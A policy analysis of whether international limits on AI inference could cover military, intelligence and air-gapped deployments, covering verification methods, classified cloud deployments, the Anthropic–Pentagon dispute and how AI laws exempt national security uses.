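# Military, Intelligence and Air-Gapped AI Inference under International Limits

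## What an international limit on AI inference would ask governments to declare

AI inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, a translation of an intercepted message, or computer code. Training comes earlier, when a developer builds the model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well on large amounts of data. An inference limit would be an agreement between states to cap the chips or computation they use to run AI models, or to ban running them for certain purposes.

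Any such agreement would soon have to deal with users who do not publish what they run. A sovereign deployment is AI inference run by or for a government's military, intelligence or other classified programmes. These deployments already exist. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are powering the US government's adoption of advanced AI. Some sovereign deployments run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks, so staff must bring in models and data on physical media.

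Training and inference run on the same kind of hardware, so an owner can move a rack of chips from one job to the other, and an inspector cannot tell from the chips alone which job they are doing. *Article II* of a draft treaty published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations, including training and inference. The two jobs differ in scale. In a 2025 report on infrastructure, Anthropic expected that training the most advanced models would take data centres of five gigawatts by 2028, while inference would need "a broad-based network of data centers". One server with eight chips can run many large models, which makes them easier to run in secret.

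The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The conversion is rough because it usually compares chips by arithmetic operations per second, while inference speed often depends on how fast a chip can read its own memory. Two states could therefore agree on the number of chips and still disagree about their total capacity.

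### Why limit inference at all

Until about 2024, developers made models more capable mainly by using more computation for training. They then introduced reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models can solve harder problems when given more computation at run time, without retraining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft agreement that relies on limits to training, and lists the shift toward run-time computation among the developments that could weaken that agreement.

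A trained model is a file, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies of it at once. The number of chips limits the total computation, and the operator chooses how to use it. An agency that doubles its chips can read twice as much intercepted traffic, or read the same traffic more carefully.

The use of inference that worries people most is AI research, because there it helps produce better models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might soon be able to. People disagree about how far this will go. Many economists expect that something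 other than thinking, such as the computation needed for experiments, would limit the progress of even a very large staff of automated researchers. But the argument for a limit on inference does not depend on the most dramatic forecast. Scher and colleagues argue that rules on training alone come too late once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, or that can automate much of AI development.

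### What the existing proposals cover

Draft agreements have aimed mostly at training. The main provision of a 2023 proposal co-written by Andrea Miotti, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of computation. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation) but let existing models keep running. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, "Plan A", in which a deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to one commentator's summary, *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, existing systems stay available for inference under that plan too.

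Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for stopping there: controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". Much of the proposed technology is also designed on the assumption that inference is harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a model's text inputs and outputs, but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Rodriguez and Cox, writing up an interview on Plan A for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices that engineers should be building. Such a kit would help to enforce a limit on training, but under a limit on inference it would confirm only that the chips were running inference,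 the activity being restricted.

As of December 2026, no international inference limit is in force, and none is close. When several AI companies called in September for a slower pace, Leicht and Singer observed that the industry had not settled whether the standard should concern what models can do or how companies divide their computation. Beijing rejected the idea, and President Trump showed no interest. In November the two governments reached an understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI, but keeping a human in charge of a strike does not limit how much inference goes into planning it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

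The closest thing to a working limit is one company's voluntary commitment. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes such "speed limits" as a principle for legislation.

### Declaration, verification and response

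In a typical arms agreement, each state first makes a declaration, a formal statement to the other parties of what it holds, where and for what purpose. The other parties verify it and respond to any discrepancy, first with questions and consultations, and later perhaps with sanctions or withdrawal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides AI agreements along similar lines, into the rules that parties commit to, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms for checking compliance.

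Verification here means any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence, though not certainty, that another is keeping the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes two routes. In unilateral verification, a state uses its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, to watch others without their cooperation. In cooperative verification, one state, the Prover, tries to demonstrate its compliance while another, the Verifier, examines the evidence. Harack and colleagues judge that the unilateral route can show the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. A limit on inference therefore depends heavily on what governments are willing to declare and show.

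The first declaration is especially important because every later check starts from it. If a state holds 50,000 chips and declares 45,000, an inspector who correctly counts the declared chips every year will still confirm a false total. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), a critique of Plan A, disputes the claim that verification can do without trust, because the parties must still trust the baseline declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. It also puts Plan A's target at about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves little room for military exemptions.

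### Three forms of limit

An inference limit could restrict the machines, the amount of work they do, or the purpose of the work.

| Form of limit | What a state declares | What a verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips held | Number, type and location of its AI chips | The count at each site is right, and the state holds no others |
| Cap on computation used | Chip-hours or operations run in each period | The figures match what the chips did, and no unlisted chips ran |
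| Ban on certain uses | Its workloads, meaning the jobs its chips run, and their purposes | Each workload is what the state says it is, and the list is complete |

A cap on chips held is the least intrusive limit, because governments would declare only numbers and addresses, which a verifier can in principle check without learning what any chip computes. The cap is blunt, since it treats a chip in a hospital and a chip in a targeting centre alike. It also has to define which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its analysis, and leaves open whether they could also be used to violate a limit.

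A cap on computation used is a limit on flow, where a cap on chips is a limit on stock. The two are linked by simple arithmetic. If a state holds *N* chips, each able to perform *r* operations per second, and keeps them working at an average fraction *u* of that speed for *t* seconds, the computation it performs is

*C = N × r × u × t*

A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents can run at most 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. To check a cap on chips, a verifier only has to establish the number of chips, *N*. If the agreement instead limits the state to 40 million chip-hours a year, the verifier must also be satisfied that the chips were idle, or doing something the cap does not count, for the other 47.6 million. A state with spare chips could also break the chip-hour cap within hours by switching them on.

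The flow of computation is difficult to measure from outside. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden computation a record of electricity use would fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the machines' declared capacity, so the record excluded practically nothing. An operator who matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. To meet that condition, a classified programme would have to hand over the work or let someone it trusts rerun it on the verifier's behalf.

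Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier confirms the register, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This suits a limit on training, because a forbidden training run needs so many chip-hours that the verifier can tolerate a modest number left unexplained. Under a cap on inference, however, every unexplained chip-hour counts against the total.

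A ban on certain uses would require governments to declare the most. The most detailed worked example is a scheme for companies, set out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). AI developers would log every workload with its chip-hours and type of chip. For inference, they would also log the account that ordered it, the model, the amount of text processed and usually a transcript. Each company would sort the entries into work that advances AI capabilities and work that does not, publish the shares (every two weeks, for instance), and submit them to an outside auditor. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computation on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. A cap lowers the capabilities share to around 20 per cent, and the customer share rises to 51 per cent. On their blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap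 starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year.

A defence ministry would object to both the scheme's definition of capabilities work and its log. Dean and Larsen concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work, and inference may or may not count, since an AI coding agent may be improving the next model or fixing the payroll system. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, the attempts are themselves inference. The log omits transcripts where the company has promised a customer to retain no data, so the auditor must categorise some of the work without reading it. Classified users would add a great deal more of this unread work. The log would still record which model ran, when, for whom and how much, which is close to what a foreign intelligence service would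 most like to know.

There is at least a crude way to verify a training pause. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that with today's tools a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is fairly easy to check that a data centre is shut down, but under a cap on inference the machines stay on, and the verifier has to tell permitted use from excess.

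### Three ways to fall outside a limit

The question is whether an inference limit could count sovereign deployments, including those on air-gapped networks, reliably enough for the other parties to keep complying, without exposing the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that treaties may have to govern even those uses in detail. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI inside weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

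The term "secret military AI" covers at least three separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

If a state runs inference at a secret site, all three forms of limit fail, because the site's chips, computation and uses are all missing from the declaration. Better monitoring of declared sites does not help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic in and out of a computing cluster. The aim is to show that no undeclared work ran on a known cluster, and the paper leaves undeclared computing resources out of its scope. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might come to want them.

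A site may also be known while its owner declares nothing about its use. Other states can see the building and its power lines, and can estimate roughly how many chips it might hold. A chip cap can still work if the parties accept an estimate with a wide margin of error, but a ban on automated AI research cannot, because other states can't tell whether the chips are translating radio traffic or designing the next AI model.

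Finally, a state may declare a site but keep inspectors out. The site's chips then count against the limit, but the other parties have only the state's word for the figure. Such a declaration is still more useful than none, because satellite images, shipping records or a defector can contradict it, and a false declaration breaks the agreement regardless of what the site was running.

An air gap does not by itself put a site in any of these positions. Inspectors could count the chips on an isolated network without connecting to it. But isolation does rule out remote reporting. For example, chips on an air-gapped network could not use the method Scher and Thiergart describe, in which chips would prove their location by responding to signals from servers around the world.

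## How AI models run on classified and isolated networks

A trained model does not need the internet to answer questions. Once its weights and the software to run them are on a machine with enough memory, it works much the same in a sealed room as in a public data centre. Isolation mainly changes how the chips, the model and later versions are brought in, and limits how much information gets out. Companies usually help an agency with some of this work, and each learns something different about how much inference the agency runs.

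### The steps of a classified deployment

The agency first needs a secure building. In the United States, the most sensitive intelligence must stay inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed and guarded space that security officials have accredited. Officials must separately approve the computers that go into it, and suppliers need clearance too. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the War Department).

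A data center's operator knows how many chips are in it, but the chip seller knows less. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and cloud companies, which may install them in commercial or classified data centers. Its sales records can establish the maximum number of chips a government could have, but they don't record how heavily the chips are used.

Someone then has to carry the model across the gap. Its file size is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one, so a model with 500 billion weights at one byte each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In May 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in locked metal briefcases under armed guard (Keating 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Vox). For the Pentagon's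 networks, Anthropic handed its models to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The cloud operator and the Pentagon then tested each model before approving it for operations.

The developer therefore knows which model went onto the network and roughly when, but not how many copies the staff inside run. If the agency picks an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer may not even know the agency has it.

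Inside the network, serving software loads the weights into the chips' memory, splits each request into tokens (fragments of words) and processes many requests together to keep the chips busy. A rule of thumb gives the computation involved:

*F ≈ 2 × P × T*

Here *F* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *T* is the number of tokens it reads and writes. Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. Suppose an agency processes a billion tokens a day, or 10,000 for each of 100,000 users, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations a day. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, and perhaps a fifth of that in practice, so the agency would need about a dozen H100s running around the clock. It would need several times as many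 if all the users logged on at the same time.

The agency can count *T* from its own records. The developer knows *P*, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. The cloud operator can measure chip-hours directly, so it needs neither number.

A deployed model, such as Claude on the department's systems, does not change by itself. A newer version arrives as a new file and goes through the same tests. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a court filing that the company could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The developer learns from each replacement that the customer still wants its models, but not how much the customer uses them.

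The best record of use is in the logs, which stay inside the isolated network. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block an answer. An auditor could calculate the amount of inference almost exactly from a full log of requests with times, users and token counts, but that log would be about as secret as the work itself.

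Some of the companies' employees work inside the secure area. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) provides for cleared engineers to help the government on site and for cleared safety researchers to be involved. These engineers may learn how busy a classified system is, but they cannot lawfully share classified figures with uncleared colleagues, who may include most of the company's management, let alone with a foreign inspector.

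| Who | Chips at the site | Chip-hours used | Tokens processed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes |
| Cloud operator | Yes | Yes | Only if it runs the serving software | Seldom |
| Model developer | Only what the customer tells it | No | Only through cleared staff or its own software inside | In outline, from the contract |
| Chip seller | A ceiling, from sales | No | No | No |

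The operator's information is the most useful for a cap on chips or computation, because it covers both quantities but not the content being processed. When an agency owns and runs its machines, there is no outside operator, so only the agency has the figures.

### The American record

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The War Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines battlefield data and helps commanders plan strikes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons.

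An agent can use more inference than a chatbot because it can work through a long task by itself and generate tokens for hours, while a chatbot responds only when someone types. The department's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network for campaign planning and battle management, so early use is probably a poor guide to later inference volumes.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Some of these companies develop models, while others mostly supply chips or data centres. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the department did not give prices or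 say when the models would arrive. The announcement is therefore evidence that deployment was permitted, but not that the military was using the models. Evidence of use came in September, when Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described how military users of Maven had adopted Grok, xAI's model, and newer versions of ChatGPT.

The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 on the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of cloud data. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers data classified as Secret. The department's announcement does not define Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Since Level 6 covers Secret data, Level 7 probably means everything above it, namely Top Secret networks and the compartmented programmes that only named people may enter. The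 term works as a label for those networks, but it is too loose for a treaty because a state could move a system in or out of the category on its own.

The Pentagon's most quoted usage figures are for GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform for office work that opened in December 2025. The department counted more than 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months and almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that a January press release described the platform as offering models at "Impact Level (IL-5) and above". However, Level 5 is unclassified, and the trade outlets Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop treat GenAI.mil as separate from the classified systems.

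Even for the unclassified platform, the number of users is a weak measure of how much inference it runs. The department reported "tens of millions of prompts" over the five months. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user sent about 15 to 70 prompts in total. A few hundred analysts running agents on a classified network could use more computation than a large share of those 1.3 million people combined.

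Classified computing has grown quickly. At the end of June 2026, AWS opened a cloud region called Secret-West, where cleared contractors can build, test and run systems with data up to the Secret level (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*). In the same week, the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, announced a cloud built with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). AWS also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Cloud customers also pay for storage and ordinary computing, so this sum can't be converted into an amount of AI use.

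A classified cloud can operate without an internet connection. As in a commercial cloud, the operator runs shared machines for many customers, but the machines are on a separate network in separate buildings. Customers now include contractors, so a declaration that listed only government-owned machines would miss inference that private companies run on the government's behalf.

CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to the largest developers, is entering the same market. In July 2026 it agreed with the defence contractor Leidos to put its platform inside SCIFs for the intelligence agencies and the War Department. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) argues that "the constraint is not chips but clearance." If that is right, the pace of accrediting secure space has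 limited classified inference more than the supply of hardware has, and partnerships like this one will ease that constraint.

Other machines will travel with the troops. AWS and the weapons company Anduril plan mobile data centres for the front line (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). The Marine Corps is looking at networks that would keep AI tools running when the link to the cloud fails (Tucker, 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). Field systems are small but hard to count because they move and may be out of contact for long periods. A unit under fire also has little reason to send usage logs back to headquarters.

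The same technique is also becoming an ordinary commercial product. On 2 December 2026, AWS began letting customers in regulated industries run Claude inside their own data centres (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). Closed installations of advanced models will soon be too common for one to indicate a secret programme.

### What a supplier can see and refuse

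A handful of companies make the best models and governments depend on them, so these suppliers might be a useful source of information for an inference limit. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence, much of it in sworn statements, about the extent of that dependence.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the War Department and others six months to phase them out. Days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department said it feared, among other things, that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during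 a military operation.

The California case did not support that fear. By August the government had backed away from it, and the District Court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The company also cannot view the department's prompts. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce.

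Anthropic did hear about at least one use of its model. According to the department, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's role in a particular operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Anthropic had evidently heard about the operation through business contacts, which is the likely way for a supplier to learn how its model is used on a system it cannot see.

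Courts are still split over the designation. The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The two courts applied different statutes, and Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the Washington case concerned a separate designation.

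The practical side of the break is more informative for an inference limit. In February, sources told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on its classified networks (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, and that the department expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying the Maven work had moved "months ago".

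A supplier can withhold its next model, forcing the customer to spend months rebuilding software around a substitute, but it cannot stop the copy already running. If a treaty had required developers to cap their customers' inference, Anthropic could not have enforced the cap on the Pentagon's networks, and the Pentagon could have switched developers in about half a year. Switching would not necessarily have changed the number of chips, which is an argument for applying limits to hardware instead of to the companies whose models run on it.

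OpenAI says it has kept more control. It announced terms with the department on 28 February, the day after the break with Anthropic. Under them, OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer). It runs its own safeguards and updates the classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers for forbidden uses). It may end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The company wrote that the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

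Software that checks every request could also count every token, so this arrangement could in principle give a developer the measurement that Anthropic lacked. But a classifier can check requests inside the classified network and send nothing out. The published terms do not specify which results reach OpenAI, or whether anyone without a clearance can read them. They also left a large gap, because as of March any service to the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would have needed a new agreement. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, despite the ban. With several suppliers serving different parts of the department, no developer would see all of the department's inference, even if each could measure its own share.

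Google's terms are closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's. Its classified contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. According to press reports cited in Fudan University's analysis, the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

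### Other states

The public record on US military AI is long partly because the United States publishes contracts, holds hearings and lets companies sue the government. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai could assemble a detailed account of US military AI from press releases, news reports and testimony, but American researchers have no comparable set of Chinese documents. A thin public record in another country does not mean that it runs little inference.

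Evidence of the Israeli military's AI use is unusually direct because some of the work ran on a commercial cloud. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 2023 attack. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, including figures on the ministry's consumption, and had not read the ministry's data. A cloud operator can therefore measure use and cut it off without seeing content, if the work runs on its own machines. The Guardian had also reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training its own language model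 on intercepted conversations. Microsoft could not measure the use of such a model if the unit ran it on its own hardware.

In 2024 the French armed forces ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange to build its main classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris, with no connection to the internet. The ministry has since signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral to use the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. This makes Mistral a likely supplier of models for the supercomputer, but the machine's workload is not public.

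Britain has bought classified hosting from American companies. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that British intelligence agencies had contracted AWS to host top-secret material in data centres inside the country, and in 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a sovereign cloud. AI models could run on this hosting, but the deals don't establish which ones do. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NATO approved AWS for "NATO Restricted" work in all member states in September 2026. Restricted is the alliance's lowest classification level, and the approval covers cloud services in general, so it doesn't establish which models run there either.

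Evidence on China comes mainly from research papers and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. A year later, Reuters found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The papers and tenders show intent and some procurement, but not the scale of deployment. They also show that militaries can use open-weight models with little involvement from the developer. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no means of preventing it.

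Public evidence is scarcest for Russia. The clearest evidence concerns weapons in the field. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found an Nvidia computing module in a Russian drone that could pick out targets by itself. That is AI inference on one small device, and it is not evidence for or against the use of large language models on Russian classified networks.

### The missing figures

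No government publishes the total number of AI chips it uses for classified work, how much power they draw or how much inference they perform. The closest to an exception is Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that received the briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and Vox reported that the machine has about 3,480 Nvidia "superchips" and a speed of around 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second.

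This count may include superchips that contain only ordinary processors, which Nvidia also sells. A Grace Hopper superchip, which includes a graphics processor, reaches about 4 petaflops in its fastest and least precise arithmetic, so Venado's total of 10 exaflops implies about 2,500 of them. Each is roughly one H100-equivalent, and running continuously they would supply about 22 million chip-hours a year. However, Venado also runs simulations of nuclear weapons, and the laboratory has not published how it divides the time, so o3 could be using most of the machine or only a small fraction.

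The scale of military activity is also a poor guide to the computation involved. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that US forces used Maven in strikes on Iran involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a language model had processed a million tokens for each target, a number chosen only for illustration, about four H100s could have kept up, by the same arithmetic as before. The true figure may be far higher, since Maven also handles images and other data, but a single server could plausibly handle the computation for a major military campaign. A cap that exempted a few hundred chips would not restrict such use.

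Location also does little to identify classified computing, since a data centre on an Army base may be commercial and a contractor's classified machines may be in an ordinary business park. No regulator is collecting figures, because most AI laws exempt military systems. Even governments may not have totals for their own use. In the United States, the NSA, the nuclear laboratories and the armed services buy from different suppliers and run separate networks, and most cleared officials don't know that the most secret programmes exist. A government in this position would have to give some office the authority to add up its classified inference before it could declare the total to anyone else.

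## Why laws and draft agreements leave out military and intelligence AI

Lawmakers have nearly always decided not to apply ordinary AI rules to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Some exclusions depend on who uses the AI, some on its purpose, and some on the computer system it belongs to. The wording matters for an inference limit because negotiators tend to borrow existing language. It could determine, for example, whether the limit covers a commercial data centre that serves both a hospital and an air force.

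### How the exclusions are worded

The third paragraph of *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains two exclusions. One preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. The other exempts AI systems to the extent that someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does so. The second exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers a private contractor's use of software to analyse drone footage for an army, but not the army's use of the same software to distribute flood relief.

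Under Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an army may still use the system for military work outside the Act. The same is true of a system sold only to civilians that an army later adopts. On a shared cloud, the Act therefore applies to a model when it answers a hospital's request but not when it answers an air force's request on the same chips a second later.

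The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption more narrowly than the Act does, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. Few large language models would qualify, since developers build them for general use, yet the Act plainly exempts their military use. Negotiators settled the exemption's wording only in the last stage of their talks. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, argues that the exclusion conflicts with EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

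The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities whose purpose is to protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. In practice, each government judges which activities qualify. The article also excludes all matters of national defence unconditionally. In the shared data centre, the air force's work would be outside the convention automatically, while an intelligence agency's work would be outside it if the government chose.

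American rules exempt AI mainly according to the system it belongs to. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets requirements for federal agencies but excludes AI used "as a component of a National Security System". The legal definition, reproduced by NIST, the US standards agency, covers any information system whose use involves intelligence, cryptology for national security, or command of military forces or weapons. It also covers systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions and those that the government always protects as classified. Military use alone does not make a routine business application such as payroll critical, so an unclassified office platform like GenAI.mil might not count as a National Security System.

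The definition also covers systems run by contractors. The Department of Energy's *National Security System* glossary entry lists this definition alongside an older one, which covered only systems "operated by the United States Government". A classified cloud run by Amazon would arguably have fallen outside the older definition, but it falls within the newer one. In a shared commercial data centre, the newer definition covers only the machines that make up the agency's system, and the rest of the building stays under ordinary rules.

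Federal agencies also compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which is the nearest American equivalent to a declaration. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether to report it, but requires them to leave out AI in national security systems and any AI used "within the Intelligence Community". The second exclusion depends only on who uses the AI, so it covers even an intelligence agency's payroll assistant.

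These systems have their own rules, some of them secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to issue a separate policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as national manager for these systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the memorandum also sets deadlines for managing an inventory of them. The NSA director could therefore plausibly add up the government's classified inference, although an inventory of systems need not record how many chips each one contains.

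The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to the non-military domain. It takes up military AI in separate resolutions. The word "domain" could refer to the user, the purpose or the system. The panel could study the total electricity use of a data centre that an air force shares with civilian users, but it would have no clear mandate to ask how much of that electricity the air force uses.

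The table applies each wording to three customers of one commercial cloud.

| Rule | What the exclusion turns on | Public hospital | Air force planning strikes | Intelligence agency's payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose | Covered | Outside | Arguable |
| Council of Europe convention | Purpose for security, subject matter for defence | Covered | Outside | Arguable |
| Vought's rules for US agencies | System | Covered if federal | Outside | Partly covered, unless the system is classified |
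| OMB's inventory of AI uses | System, or user for intelligence agencies | Covered if federal | Outside | Outside |
| UN panel and dialogue | "Domain" | Covered | Outside | Unclear |

All five wordings treat strike planning the same way. For an inference limit, the main difference between them is whether anyone could count the chips that are still covered. Suppose the data centre holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, and military jobs occupy between 2,000 and 12,000 of them depending on the hour. Under a purpose test, the number of chips that count against the limit changes all day, and only the operator knows it. A government could exceed the limit by relabelling civilian jobs as military. Under a user test, the number changes less, but a government could still lower it by moving civilian work into its defence ministry. A system test gives a fixed number if the military has its own machines, because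 the operator assigns them once and an inspector can count the others. If negotiators have to exclude something, a system test would weaken the limit least, provided they also require the excluded work to stay on separate hardware.

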